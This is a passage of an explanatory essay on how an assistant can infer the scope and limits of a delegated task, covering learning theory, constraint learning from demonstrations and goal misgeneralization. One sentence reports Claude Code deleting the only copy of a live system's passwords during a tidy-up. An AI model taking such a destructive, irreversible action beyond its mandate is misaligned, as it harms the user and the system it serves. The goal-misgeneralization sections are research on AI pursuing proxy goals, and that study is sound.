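Learning theory has exact results about what can be learned from positive examples. Mark Gold studied this problem for languages in 1967, treating each language as a set of strings. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes it as a game. An opponent secretly picks one set from a known list and reveals only members of that set, one at a time and in any order, with every member eventually appearing. After each one, the learner guesses a set on the list but is never told whether the guess is correct. The learner *identifies the set in the limit* if, after some point, all its guesses are correct.

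Gold proved that for some lists no learner can always succeed. To see why, imagine an endless series of numbered shops, each of which sends promotions forever. The user wants to archive promotions from shop 1 only, or from shops 1 and 2, or from shops 1 to 3, and so on, or else from every shop. The opponent can defeat any learner as follows:

1. It shows mail from shop 1 until the learner guesses "shop 1 only". If the learner never does, the opponent carries on forever, and the learner has failed on that set.
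2. It then shows mail from shops 1 and 2 until the learner guesses "shops 1 and 2".
3. It keeps adding one shop at a time in this way, going back to fill in any messages it has skipped.

If the stages go on forever, the opponent reveals every promotion from every shop, so the right answer is "every shop". But the learner gives a wrong answer at the end of every stage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar proof with sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers.

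In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists avoid the problem. Each set $L_i$ on the list must have a *telltale*, a finite group of members $T_i$ that no smaller set inside $L_i$ contains in full. As Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, state the condition, for every set $L_j$ on the list,

$$T_i \subseteq L_j \;\Rightarrow\; L_j \text{ is not a proper subset of } L_i.$$

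One promotion from shop 3 is a telltale for "shops 1 to 3", because the two smaller sets don't contain it. "Every shop" has no telltale, because any finite number of promotions comes from finitely many shops, and some smaller set contains them all.

Every finite list of hypotheses meets Angluin's condition, including the four about the inbox. A learner deciding between "any promotion" and "any bulk mail" can guess promotions until the user archives a newsletter, and then switch, so it will eventually settle on the right answer. But however many promotions the user has archived, the next email could be a newsletter, so a learner that has seen only promotions can't know whether its current guess is right.

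### Acting correctly without knowing the set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from naming the set to producing new members of it. They proved that this is possible for any *countable* list of infinite sets, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. After some point, everything the learner produces is new and valid, even though it may never identify the true set.

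In the example of the numbered shops, once the user has archived a promotion from shop 3, the assistant can safely archive anything from shops 1 to 3, because every hypothesis that still fits allows it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the overlap of all the hypotheses that fit the *closure* of the examples. Staying within the closure is essentially the rule that Taylor and colleagues suggested, which was to treat only the unambiguously positive cases as permitted. A learner that follows this rule never goes outside the true set, as long as that set is among the hypotheses it considers.

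The closure may contain only the examples. Suppose the user's scope consists of a general rule plus any finite number of one-off exceptions. Every message archived so far could be an exception, so no other message falls within every hypothesis. To archive any other message, the learner has to go beyond what the examples guarantee.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does this by moving to smaller and smaller sets:

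1. After $t$ examples, take the first $t$ sets on the list and discard any that the examples contradict.
2. Call a remaining set *critical* if it lies inside every remaining set that comes before it on the list.
3. The critical sets are nested, each inside the one before. Choose the last, which is the smallest.
4. Produce a member of that set that has not appeared yet.

Suppose the list is (1) newsletters, (2) any bulk mail, (3) anything that arrives overnight, (4) any promotion, and (5) promotions from these three shops. The user means "any promotion".

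| Examples so far | Sets that still fit | Critical sets | The learner archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five promotions from the three shops, all overnight | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | any bulk mail |
| Then an afternoon promotion from one of those shops | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | these three shops' promotions |
| Then a promotion from a fourth shop | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | any promotion |

In the first row the learner may archive a newsletter, which is overreach. "Any promotion" isn't critical yet, because the examples have not ruled out set 3, and promotions that arrive in the daytime fall outside that set. In the second row the learner is too narrow but makes no mistakes.

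This always works because the true set has some position on the list, so only finitely many sets come before it. If an earlier set lacks a member of the true set, the opponent must eventually reveal that member, and the learner then discards the set. Once all such sets are gone, every remaining earlier set contains the true set, so the true set stays critical from then on. Any later critical set lies inside the true set, so the learner produces only valid members whichever one it chooses. But the learner can't tell when it has reached this stage, and the wait may be extremely long. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Generation* that even simple families of languages can require more examples than any computable bound.

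### What the learner gives up

The sets the algorithm falls back on can cover very little of the true set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between *validity* (producing only members of the true set) and *breadth* (covering a good part of it). An assistant overreaches when it fails at validity and underreaches when it fails at breadth.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a learner could eventually produce everything in the true set and nothing else. They proved that this is impossible for most collections of sets and a large class of language models, including those that generate text one token at a time, even when the examples arrive at random rather than in an order controlled by an opponent.

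Partial breadth is sometimes achievable. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) summarises earlier work in which the same two researchers ranked the members of the true set and measured what share of longer and longer stretches of the ranking the learner produces. One learner can always guarantee half. It can't guarantee more because the opponent also reveals one member each round, and the learner gets no credit for repeating it. If the learner produces $C$ members for each example, the benchmark rises to $C/(C+1)$. This is encouraging for delegation because an assistant that archived 99 emails for each one the user archived would have a benchmark of 99%.

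Even an assistant that archives most promotions might ignore a whole region of the mailbox. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure the share covered in the worst-covered large region. For some collections of sets, the best possible guarantee on this measure is zero. Suppose part of the inbox holds one promotion from each of 100 shops, and the assistant archives a shop's mail only after the user gives an example from that shop. That example is the shop's only message, so the assistant never archives anything in this part of the inbox. With two messages from each shop, it could archive half.

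When the cases vary along two or more dimensions, there may be no best learner. Kleinberg and Wei construct a collection of sets in which one learner guarantees a share of at least 1/4 if a particular set $S$ is the true one, and another guarantees at least 1/2 if any other set is. But if a single learner guarantees $x$ for $S$ and $y$ for every other set, then $x + y \leq 1/2$, so a learner that guarantees 1/2 for the other sets guarantees nothing for $S$. The designer therefore has to decide which possible targets matter most.

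### What negative examples and feedback change

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for any countable collection, a learner can eventually achieve both validity and breadth if it also sees negative examples, which are cases from outside the true set. They suggest that feedback given to a language model after its main training may serve as negative examples. A user who moves a newsletter back to the inbox also provides one, if the assistant notices the move.

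The choice of negative examples matters. Anastasopoulos and colleagues studied a version with two unknown sets, a target set $K$ and a harmful set $H$ that may overlap it. The learner sees labelled examples of both and must produce new members of $K$ that are not in $H$. The negative examples cover only $H$, and cases outside both sets may never be labelled. With only these partial negative examples, identifying the safe set, the part of $K$ outside $H$, remains impossible in general.

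Even producing safe members is at least as hard as Gold's identification problem. Someone with a learner that could always do it could test whether one set lies inside another. They would take any two sets that fit the examples, call the first the target and the second harmful, and run the learner. If it found nothing safe, the first set would have to lie inside the second. By repeating this test, they could order the sets that still fit, putting each one before any larger set that contains it, and always guess the first. That would identify the true set in the limit, which Gold proved is impossible in general.

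Safe generation becomes possible if every possible target has infinitely many members outside every possible harmful set. The learner can then assume the smallest target and the largest harmful set that fit the examples, and act only on members of that target outside that harmful set. Without that guarantee, this approach may leave nothing to act on, even when many safe cases exist. Suppose an assistant adopts "these three shops' promotions" as its scope and "anything that might contain a voucher" as the harm to avoid. If all three shops put vouchers in their promotions, it will archive nothing, although the user would have been glad for it to archive other shops' mail. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that defining harm too broadly can itself make the task intractable.

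### How many mistakes along the way

A learner that eventually stops making mistakes may have made one or a million. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, count the mistakes instead of asking when the last one happens. A learner can make its last mistake very late even if it makes only one. For example, if two possible sets share a million members, the opponent can reveal all the shared members before forcing the learner's only mistake.

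For a finite list of $N$ sets, they give an algorithm that makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, rounded down. Each set starts with a weight of 1. At every step the learner produces the new case whose containing sets have the greatest total weight. When the next example arrives, the learner discards the sets that lack it and doubles the weight of each remaining set that did not contain the learner's last choice. The true set's weight therefore doubles with each mistake, reaching $2^m$ after $m$ mistakes. Because the learner always picks the case with the most weight, the total weight never rises above $N$, so $2^m$ can be no more than $N$. The limit is two mistakes for four sets and nine for 1,000.

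When the list of possible sets is infinite, a learner cannot always both make few mistakes and settle quickly. The same method makes at most about 30 mistakes when the true set is the 1,000th on the list, and this number grows only with the logarithm of the position. But the method may take longer to settle on sets near the start. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for some lists, any learner that settles about as quickly as the best earlier algorithms must make a number of mistakes proportional to the true set's position, or roughly 1,000 in this example.

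### How well this describes a mandate

None of these theorems is about permission, so applying them to an assistant is an analogy. Part of the analogy fits well. The user's scope is like the unknown set, and the archived emails are like its revealed members. An assistant that can't identify the scope can still stay within it by choosing a smaller scope inside it, but it will then underreach, leaving out some emails the user meant to include.

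But the theorems let the learner choose what to produce, whereas someone who hands over an inbox wants a decision about every message, including the newsletter at the top. Kleinberg and Mullainathan come closer to this with a version where the opponent also supplies the beginning of a string and the learner has to complete it. Their general result still holds if every set on the list contains arbitrarily long completions of that beginning. But even for a finite list, no fixed number of examples is enough any longer. Their counterexample has two sets that contain the same strings beginning with *a* but different strings beginning with *b*. The opponent can show any number of strings beginning with *a* and then ask the learner to complete one beginning with *b*. An assistant that has seen only promotions is in the same position when it reaches its first newsletter.

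The guarantees also depend on an opponent who eventually reveals every member of the set. A user who did that would have already archived all the mail and would not need an assistant. In other ways the theorems are too pessimistic, because they assume that the examples may arrive in the worst possible order. Most users aren't trying to mislead their assistants, and when they choose examples deliberately, the size principle gives the assistant evidence that the theorems leave out. All of the theorems also assume that the true set is on the list, which an assistant can't check.

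The most serious difference is that the theorems allow early mistakes. If the assistant archives a newsletter by mistake, the user can easily undo it, and the correction teaches the assistant something. But when Claude Code deleted the only copy of the passwords for a live system, in the tidy-up described earlier, that would also count as one mistake. A limit of two mistakes therefore offers little protection if the first is that harmful.

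Unlike the learners in these games, an assistant can choose not to act. It could use the less cautious algorithm for archiving, but delete a message only if every hypothesis that still fits allows it. If the true scope is on its list of hypotheses, it will never delete anything the user wanted kept. But if the scope might include one-off exceptions, it may not be able to delete any message without asking.

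## Working out prohibitions from demonstrations

The learners in these theorems treat an archived email only as a member of a set, but the user who archived it had a goal and could have reached it in other ways. Suppose the user has spent weeks archiving promotions one at a time, although the mail program has a button that archives everything it classes as advertising. If the user knows about the button, the most likely reason for avoiding it is that it would also archive something the user wants to keep. An assistant that understands the user's goal therefore has some evidence that the button is off limits, even without a negative example.

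This inference works only if the assistant is right about what the user wants and how competent the user is. Someone who enjoys browsing the offers, or who has never noticed the button, would leave it alone too.

Most research on the problem comes from robotics. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses somebody's behaviour to infer a *reward function*, a way of scoring outcomes that would make the behaviour a good choice. *Inverse constraint learning* infers limits that the behaviour respects. Under a reward function, a large enough gain in speed could outweigh the penalty for a collision, whereas a constraint rules out the collision whatever the gain. The limits of an assistant's task are constraints, since it can't make up for deleting an important email by archiving a thousand promotional ones.

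### Cheaper routes that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned the argument about the button into an algorithm. It takes safe demonstrations of several tasks, such as driving from one point to another, and assumes that the same unknown constraint applies to all of them. It also needs to know how the robot can move and what cost the demonstrator was minimising, such as the length of the path. It then works as follows:

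1. For each demonstration, generate other routes between the same two points that the robot could follow and that cost less.
2. Treat each of these routes as unsafe, because a demonstrator who wanted the lowest cost would otherwise have taken it.
3. Divide the space into cells, and search for a way of marking cells as forbidden that explains both kinds of route.
4. To find out which cells must be forbidden, assume that each one in turn is safe. If no explanation remains, that cell is certainly forbidden.

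If $O(z)$ is 1 for a forbidden cell and 0 for a permitted one, an explanation has to satisfy

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper route}} O(z) \geq 1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper route.

In a small test, the forbidden region was a U-shape on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Before any demonstrations there are $2^{25}$ possible forbidden regions, or about 34 million. The number still possible fell like this:

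| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrated routes | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three possibilities differ on which of two cells are prohibited. No further demonstration could show which possibility is correct, because no task has a more efficient route that passes through only one of the two cells.

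When a user avoids an easier route, the AI can infer only that something on it is forbidden. If the button archives promotions, receipts and travel bookings, the AI can't tell which of these the user wants to keep. But suppose the user also avoids a second button that archives just promotions and receipts, and archives promotions by hand. Then the user must be avoiding the second button because it archives receipts. Chou and colleagues' algorithm similarly narrows down what is forbidden by generating routes that match the demonstration except at one point.

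Some prohibitions cannot be learned from any number of demonstrations. Chou and colleagues proved that, for a robot that moves in steps, the method can identify forbidden points with certainty only within one step of the forbidden region's edge. A point can be proved forbidden only if every other point on the route is known to be safe, so it must be one step from a safe point. If the demonstrator is minimizing path length, a demonstration in a straight line reveals no prohibitions, because no shorter route exists. Similarly, an assistant learns much less about what is forbidden from a user who takes the most direct approach than from one who takes a less direct one.

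The choice of features can make up for a shortage of examples. In one test, a robot had to avoid steep ground, and the algorithm looked for a limit on slope instead of marking places on the map. It recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration.

The demonstrator's imperfect skill is a harder problem. If people's routes are up to 10% worse than the best one, a route that is 5% better than theirs may be one they missed. When Chou and colleagues used human drivers in a simulator, they treated a route as certainly unsafe only if it was more than 10% better than the driver's. Below that threshold, they lowered the probability that the route was unsafe steadily from 1 to 0 as its advantage shrank to nothing. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

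Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, removed the need to know in advance how the robot moves, with a method that learns this from the demonstrations. The method then makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions, predicts where they would lead, and keeps the changes that would have earned more reward. The comparison includes an estimate of the reward still available afterwards. Without that estimate, an action that made a quick gain but left the robot stuck would look like a forbidden shortcut. If the demonstrator was optimal and the predictions were exact, every change the method keeps must break the constraint somewhere. The method trains a neural network to mark the movements predicted from these changes as forbidden, so no robot has to do anything unsafe to provide negative examples.

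In four simulated mazes, the learned forbidden regions overlapped with the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The main rival method scored 0.43, although it also received data that could include violations. On five simulated robots, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than the rival, but a four-legged robot still broke its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 time steps, down from 82.

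A further test, in which the method was given the type of limit to look for, shows how much its accuracy depends on the demonstrator's skill. From a single demonstration, it estimated one robot's position limit at −2.98, when the true value was −3. For another robot with the same limit, whose demonstration was further from optimal, it estimated −2.05.

### Places that nobody had a reason to visit

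These methods require knowing the demonstrator's goal. If several demonstrators have different goals, an algorithm has to infer those goals and the constraints they share together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried this on a 6-by-6 grid with two simulated experts, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter the water. From 20 unlabelled routes, the algorithm correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells as forbidden just because neither expert had entered them.

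The size principle helps to explain this mistake. The algorithm considers forbidding any cell that no expert visited. Each cell it forbids leaves fewer possible routes, which makes the observed ones more probable, and the algorithm stops only when the gain in probability becomes too small. An unvisited cell is good evidence of a prohibition if it would have been a useful shortcut, but very weak evidence if it was out of everyone's way. An assistant that had only seen a user handle mail on weekdays could make the same mistake and conclude that it must not touch the inbox on Sundays.

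### The convex hull of the demonstrations

One way around the problem is to assume only that the demonstrations are safe, not that the demonstrators were skilled or that their goals are known. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, using a method called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. CoCoRL describes each policy $\pi$ by a list of numbers $f(\pi)$, the expected totals of certain features over time, with later steps counting for less. In driving, these features could include how often the car speeds and how often it gets too close to another car. Each policy is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Each constraint puts a cap $\xi_j$ on some weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights $\phi_j$:

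$$\phi_j \cdot f(\pi) \leq \xi_j.$$

The method takes the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all their points. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the demonstrations, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Any policy at such a point is safe, because

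$$\phi_j \cdot f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \phi_j \cdot f(\pi_i) \leq \sum_i \lambda_i \, \xi_j = \xi_j.$$

In words, an average of numbers that are all below a cap is also below the cap.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe look after similar mailboxes for the same employer, under the same unstated rules. The two features are the share of bulk mail each person archives and the share they delete. Ana is at (0.2, 0.2), Ben at (0.6, 0.2) and Chloe at (0.2, 0.6), so the hull is a triangle. Its sides correspond to three limits: archiving at least 20%, deleting at least 20%, and leaving at least 20% in the inbox.

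An assistant that archives 30% and deletes 30% is inside the triangle. It could reach these rates by working like Ana half the time, like Ben a quarter of the time and like Chloe a quarter of the time. An assistant that archives 50% and deletes 50% is outside the triangle because it leaves nothing in the inbox. The employer may want some bulk mail to stay there.

The hull also excludes (0.1, 0.1), a policy that does less of both. This may be right, since the employer may want staff to clear out a certain amount. If the assistant assumes that archiving or deleting less never breaks a rule, it can include this point. The safe region then expands to include every policy that archives and deletes no more than some policy in the triangle does.

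Without a further assumption like this one, no point outside the hull is guaranteed to be safe. The employer's rules might be exactly the three sides of the triangle. All three people would then be obeying them, and every policy outside the triangle would break at least one rule. The hull therefore includes only policies that are guaranteed to be safe, but it may leave out other safe ones.

If the demonstrators were also optimal, their choices would show that some policies are forbidden. Lindner and colleagues assume here that a person's goal is a weighted sum of the features and that the person isn't indifferent among all the demonstrated policies. If Ana chose the best allowed policy for her goal, she must like it at least as much as Ben's, which has more archiving, and Chloe's, which has more deletion. So she wants less of at least one and doesn't want more of the other. She would have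 liked (0.1, 0.1) even better, and since she didn't choose it, it must be forbidden. This contradicts the assumption that doing less never breaks a rule, so an assistant can't assume both that and that the demonstrators were optimal. The assistant still can't tell whether (0.5, 0.5) is allowed, because Ben may dislike deleting mail and Chloe may dislike archiving it.

For a mailbox, the assumption that Ana acts optimally is the less believable of the two, because people stop tidying when they get bored. This is a good reason to build the safe region only from what people did, and to be slower to draw conclusions from what they didn't do.

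The hull handles absolute prohibitions well. If none of the three ever forwards a message to a stranger, no average of their policies does either. But the hull can fail for rules that aren't caps on weighted sums. If the employer's rule was "either archive bulk mail or delete it, but don't do both", one person could obey it by archiving and another by deleting, but a mixture of their policies would do both and break the rule.

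### Why an inferred reward can be unsafe

Lindner and colleagues prove that using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward, and relying on that reward to account for the prohibitions, can fail even with a perfect demonstration. Their example has two actions, neither of which may happen more than half the time, so the only permitted policy is an even split. An assistant would face the same constraints if, for instance, it had to share incoming requests between two colleagues, with neither receiving more than half.

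If an algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the even split optimal, any function it finds must give both actions the same reward, since otherwise always choosing the action with the higher reward would be better. But equal rewards also make it optimal to send every request to one colleague, which breaks the rule.

A shared penalty added to each person's own reward doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one demonstrator is indifferent between the two colleagues, another values sending a request to the second colleague by one extra point, and both have to split the requests evenly. The penalties for the two actions must be equal to explain the first demonstrator's behavior, but must differ by one point to explain the second's. No single pair of penalties can explain both, even though the algorithm knows each person's reward.

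Experiments by Lindner and colleagues support this. They first used 10 by 10 grids with 20 goals, 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, and 4 constraints, repeating each test with 100 random seeds. CoCoRL always produced safe policies, which approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies, even though one received the demonstrators' true rewards. An idealised imitator, which copied whichever demonstrated policy best suited the new goal, did as well as CoCoRL at first, but became unsafe when the agent's movement changed, because the same actions then led to different results.

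They also tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator at a four-way intersection. Driving counted as safe if the car exceeded the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, got too close to other cars in at most 20%, left the road in at most 10% and collided in at most 5%. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL stayed safe and drove well. With fewer, it sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car stood still in front of the intersection. The cars trained with inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars when doing so increased their reward.

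In one test, every demonstration turned left or right, and CoCoRL still learned to drive straight on safely. It avoided underreach because the researchers chose to build the hull from only four features, all describing unwanted events. If they had included a feature for going straight, its value would have been zero in every demonstration, and the hull would have ruled out going straight just as it rules out forwarding mail to strangers. They note that using all the features would take more, and more varied, demonstrations. Someone therefore has to decide which differences could matter before the demonstrations can show where the limits are.

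### Treating a stated reward as evidence

When people state a reward instead of giving demonstrations, an AI still has to infer what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a stated reward is only evidence of what its designer wants. The designer chose it to work in the situations they had in mind, and in other situations it may lead to behaviour they never wanted.

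Their method, *inverse reward design*, applies Bayes' rule to the stated reward $\tilde{r}$:

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde{r}, M) \propto P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, M)\, P(r^*),$$

where $r^*$ is a candidate for the true reward and $M$ is the environment the designer had in mind. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in that environment, as judged by the true reward.

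Suppose a developer gives a mail assistant 1 point for each promotion it archives and subtracts 5 for each personal letter. Archiving an invoice scores 0 because the developer didn't think of invoices, and the test mailboxes contained none. This scoring would have produced the same behaviour in those tests whatever the developer thinks about invoices, so the 0 isn't evidence of whether the assistant may archive them. If the test mailboxes had been full of invoices, the same 0 would have been good evidence that archiving them does no harm.

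The assistant can then plan cautiously. For example, a button might archive ten promotions and one invoice. The literal reward for pressing it is 10, but if archiving an invoice could plausibly be worth anything from 0 to −20, the true reward is somewhere between 10 and −10. Archiving the ten promotions one at a time earns 10 in every case, so a planner that maximises the worst-case reward will avoid the button. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this rule and an alternative, which compares each action's reward with that of a reference case.

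Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in experiments that this approach can reduce harmful side effects of a badly specified reward. Like CoCoRL, though, it needs suitable features. If the assistant can't tell an invoice from a promotion, it has no reason to be uncertain. And if it takes seriously the possibility that archiving anything new could be disastrous, it won't do anything new.

### When a limitation looks like a rule

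A demonstrator may also avoid something that isn't forbidden in itself because it would lead to something forbidden. For example, someone who drives through a forest without hitting a tree also never gets so close to one, at such a speed, that a crash would be unavoidable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set of all states from which failure is inevitable, including failure itself. Engineers call this set the *backward reachable tube*.

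A driver who never hits a tree can never enter the tube, the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, because a crash would follow. A driver who stays out of the tube also never hits a tree. The two rules permit exactly the same driving, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which one the driver had in mind. The researchers prove that an ideal learner marks exactly the tube as forbidden, provided that the demonstrators are varied enough to visit every state outside it.

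The tube depends on the vehicle. The researchers simulated two cars avoiding a round obstacle, one agile and one sluggish, and learned a constraint from about 200 tasks for each. The agile car could turn away at the last moment, so its learned constraint was close to the obstacle itself. The sluggish car's constraint covered a noticeably larger area. If the agile car used that larger constraint, it would avoid places where it could drive safely. Using a very agile car's constraint for a sluggish car causes fewer problems, as long as the sluggish car accounts for its own abilities when planning ahead.

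If a mail program deletes messages permanently, its user may never delete anything, and an assistant could learn "never delete" as a rule. The user's real concern is losing mail, so the rule becomes too strict when the user moves to a program that keeps deleted mail for 30 days. A move in the other direction is more dangerous, because an assistant that had copied the user's habit of deleting freely could destroy mail for good. An assistant that had learned to avoid losing mail would check whether it could undo the deletion.

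Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the particular system, or collecting demonstrations from several systems and keeping only the prohibitions they all share. There is some evidence that more abstract constraints carry over. *ILCL* (2025) describes a method that learns constraints as logical statements about how a task unfolds over time. A real robot arm used these constraints to insert a peg into holes tilted at three new angles. But the tests changed the hole, not the robot's agility, so they don't show that the constraints would carry over to a more or less agile robot.

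### Asking about what the demonstrations leave open

Some of this ambiguity would disappear if the learner could choose which demonstration to see next. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks starting points and goals for which a new demonstration should reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. An assistant could do the same by showing the user a newsletter and asking what to do with it. But the assistant still has to know what it is uncertain about, and the usual way of interpreting demonstrations can hide this.

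Inverse reinforcement learning generally treats a feature that varies a lot between demonstrations as unimportant. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that the demonstrator may not have been paying attention to it. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass at various distances from a laptop. The robot could conclude that the laptop doesn't matter and later carry the coffee over it.

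In this model, the effect of feature $i$ on a demonstration depends on the product $\beta_i \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about the feature and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attended to it. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, any value of $\theta_i$ fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore measures how much each feature varies and compares this with simulations in which a demonstrator either pursued the feature or ignored it. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then says what it is still uncertain about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to the features it asked about.

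Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers told all of them in advance that the cup should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. These effects are small, and the robot's question always named the right feature, which a real system couldn't guarantee. Still, people who knew all four goals did not supply the missing information until the robot named the feature.

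The expired vouchers from earlier are a similar case. If a user has archived promotions with both valid and expired vouchers, the assistant might conclude that expiry dates don't matter, but the user may never have looked at the dates. The assistant would learn more by asking one question about vouchers than by seeing another dozen archived promotions.

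## How training data teaches the wrong scope

The methods for learning constraints start from features that somebody has chosen, so a researcher can at least say what kinds of rule they might learn. A developer who trains a neural network on thousands of mailboxes has no such list of features. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the examples. Many different settings of the weights match the examples about equally well, and they can amount to different rules, so the developer has to work out from the network's behaviour which rule it follows.

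### Many networks fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out examples. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. Developers normally use them to test a model, but this test can't distinguish between models that all pass it.

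D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times on the same labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary held-out photographs, the networks' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

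The wider spread matters more here than the lower average. If the photographs had taught a bad shortcut, all 50 networks should have learned it. Training data can teach such shortcuts. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches of skin. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any network trained to get the best score would have used it. But nothing in the ordinary photographs determined how a network should treat pixelation, so the networks differed by chance. Similarly, two copies of a mail assistant could agree about every promotion in a test and disagree about newsletters only because their random seeds differed.

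Besides chance, *inductive biases* influence what a system learns. Every learning method has these tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed one such bias using *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards fitted "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" equally well, so the preference for colour came from the learner. An inductive bias works much like the prior in Tenenbaum's model, except that nobody chose it and it is hard to inspect.

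### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations, where the system remains capable. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. A program generates endlessly varied levels, but the character always starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earn the same reward.

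Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The test score alone could hide this, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. But a script that randomly moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin still on screen behind it. A test of a mail assistant could be misleading in the same way. If nine out of ten pieces of bulk mail in the test are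 promotions, an assistant that archives all bulk mail instead of only promotions will still be right nine times out of ten.

Each of Langosco and colleagues' agents had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward was still to come. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 trials the agent carried on to the right, even though its reward estimate was highest just before the wall. So the two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a study of agents that can ask for help, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state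 did not represent the coin at all.

The 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the coin's position, the one feature that could have separated the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. In the inbox example, the equivalent would be a newsletter that the user chose to keep.

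Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe the problem formally. Let $R$ be the true goal, $\tilde{R}$ a proxy for it, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under goal $R$ in level $\theta$. The level fails to distinguish the proxy from the true goal when

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

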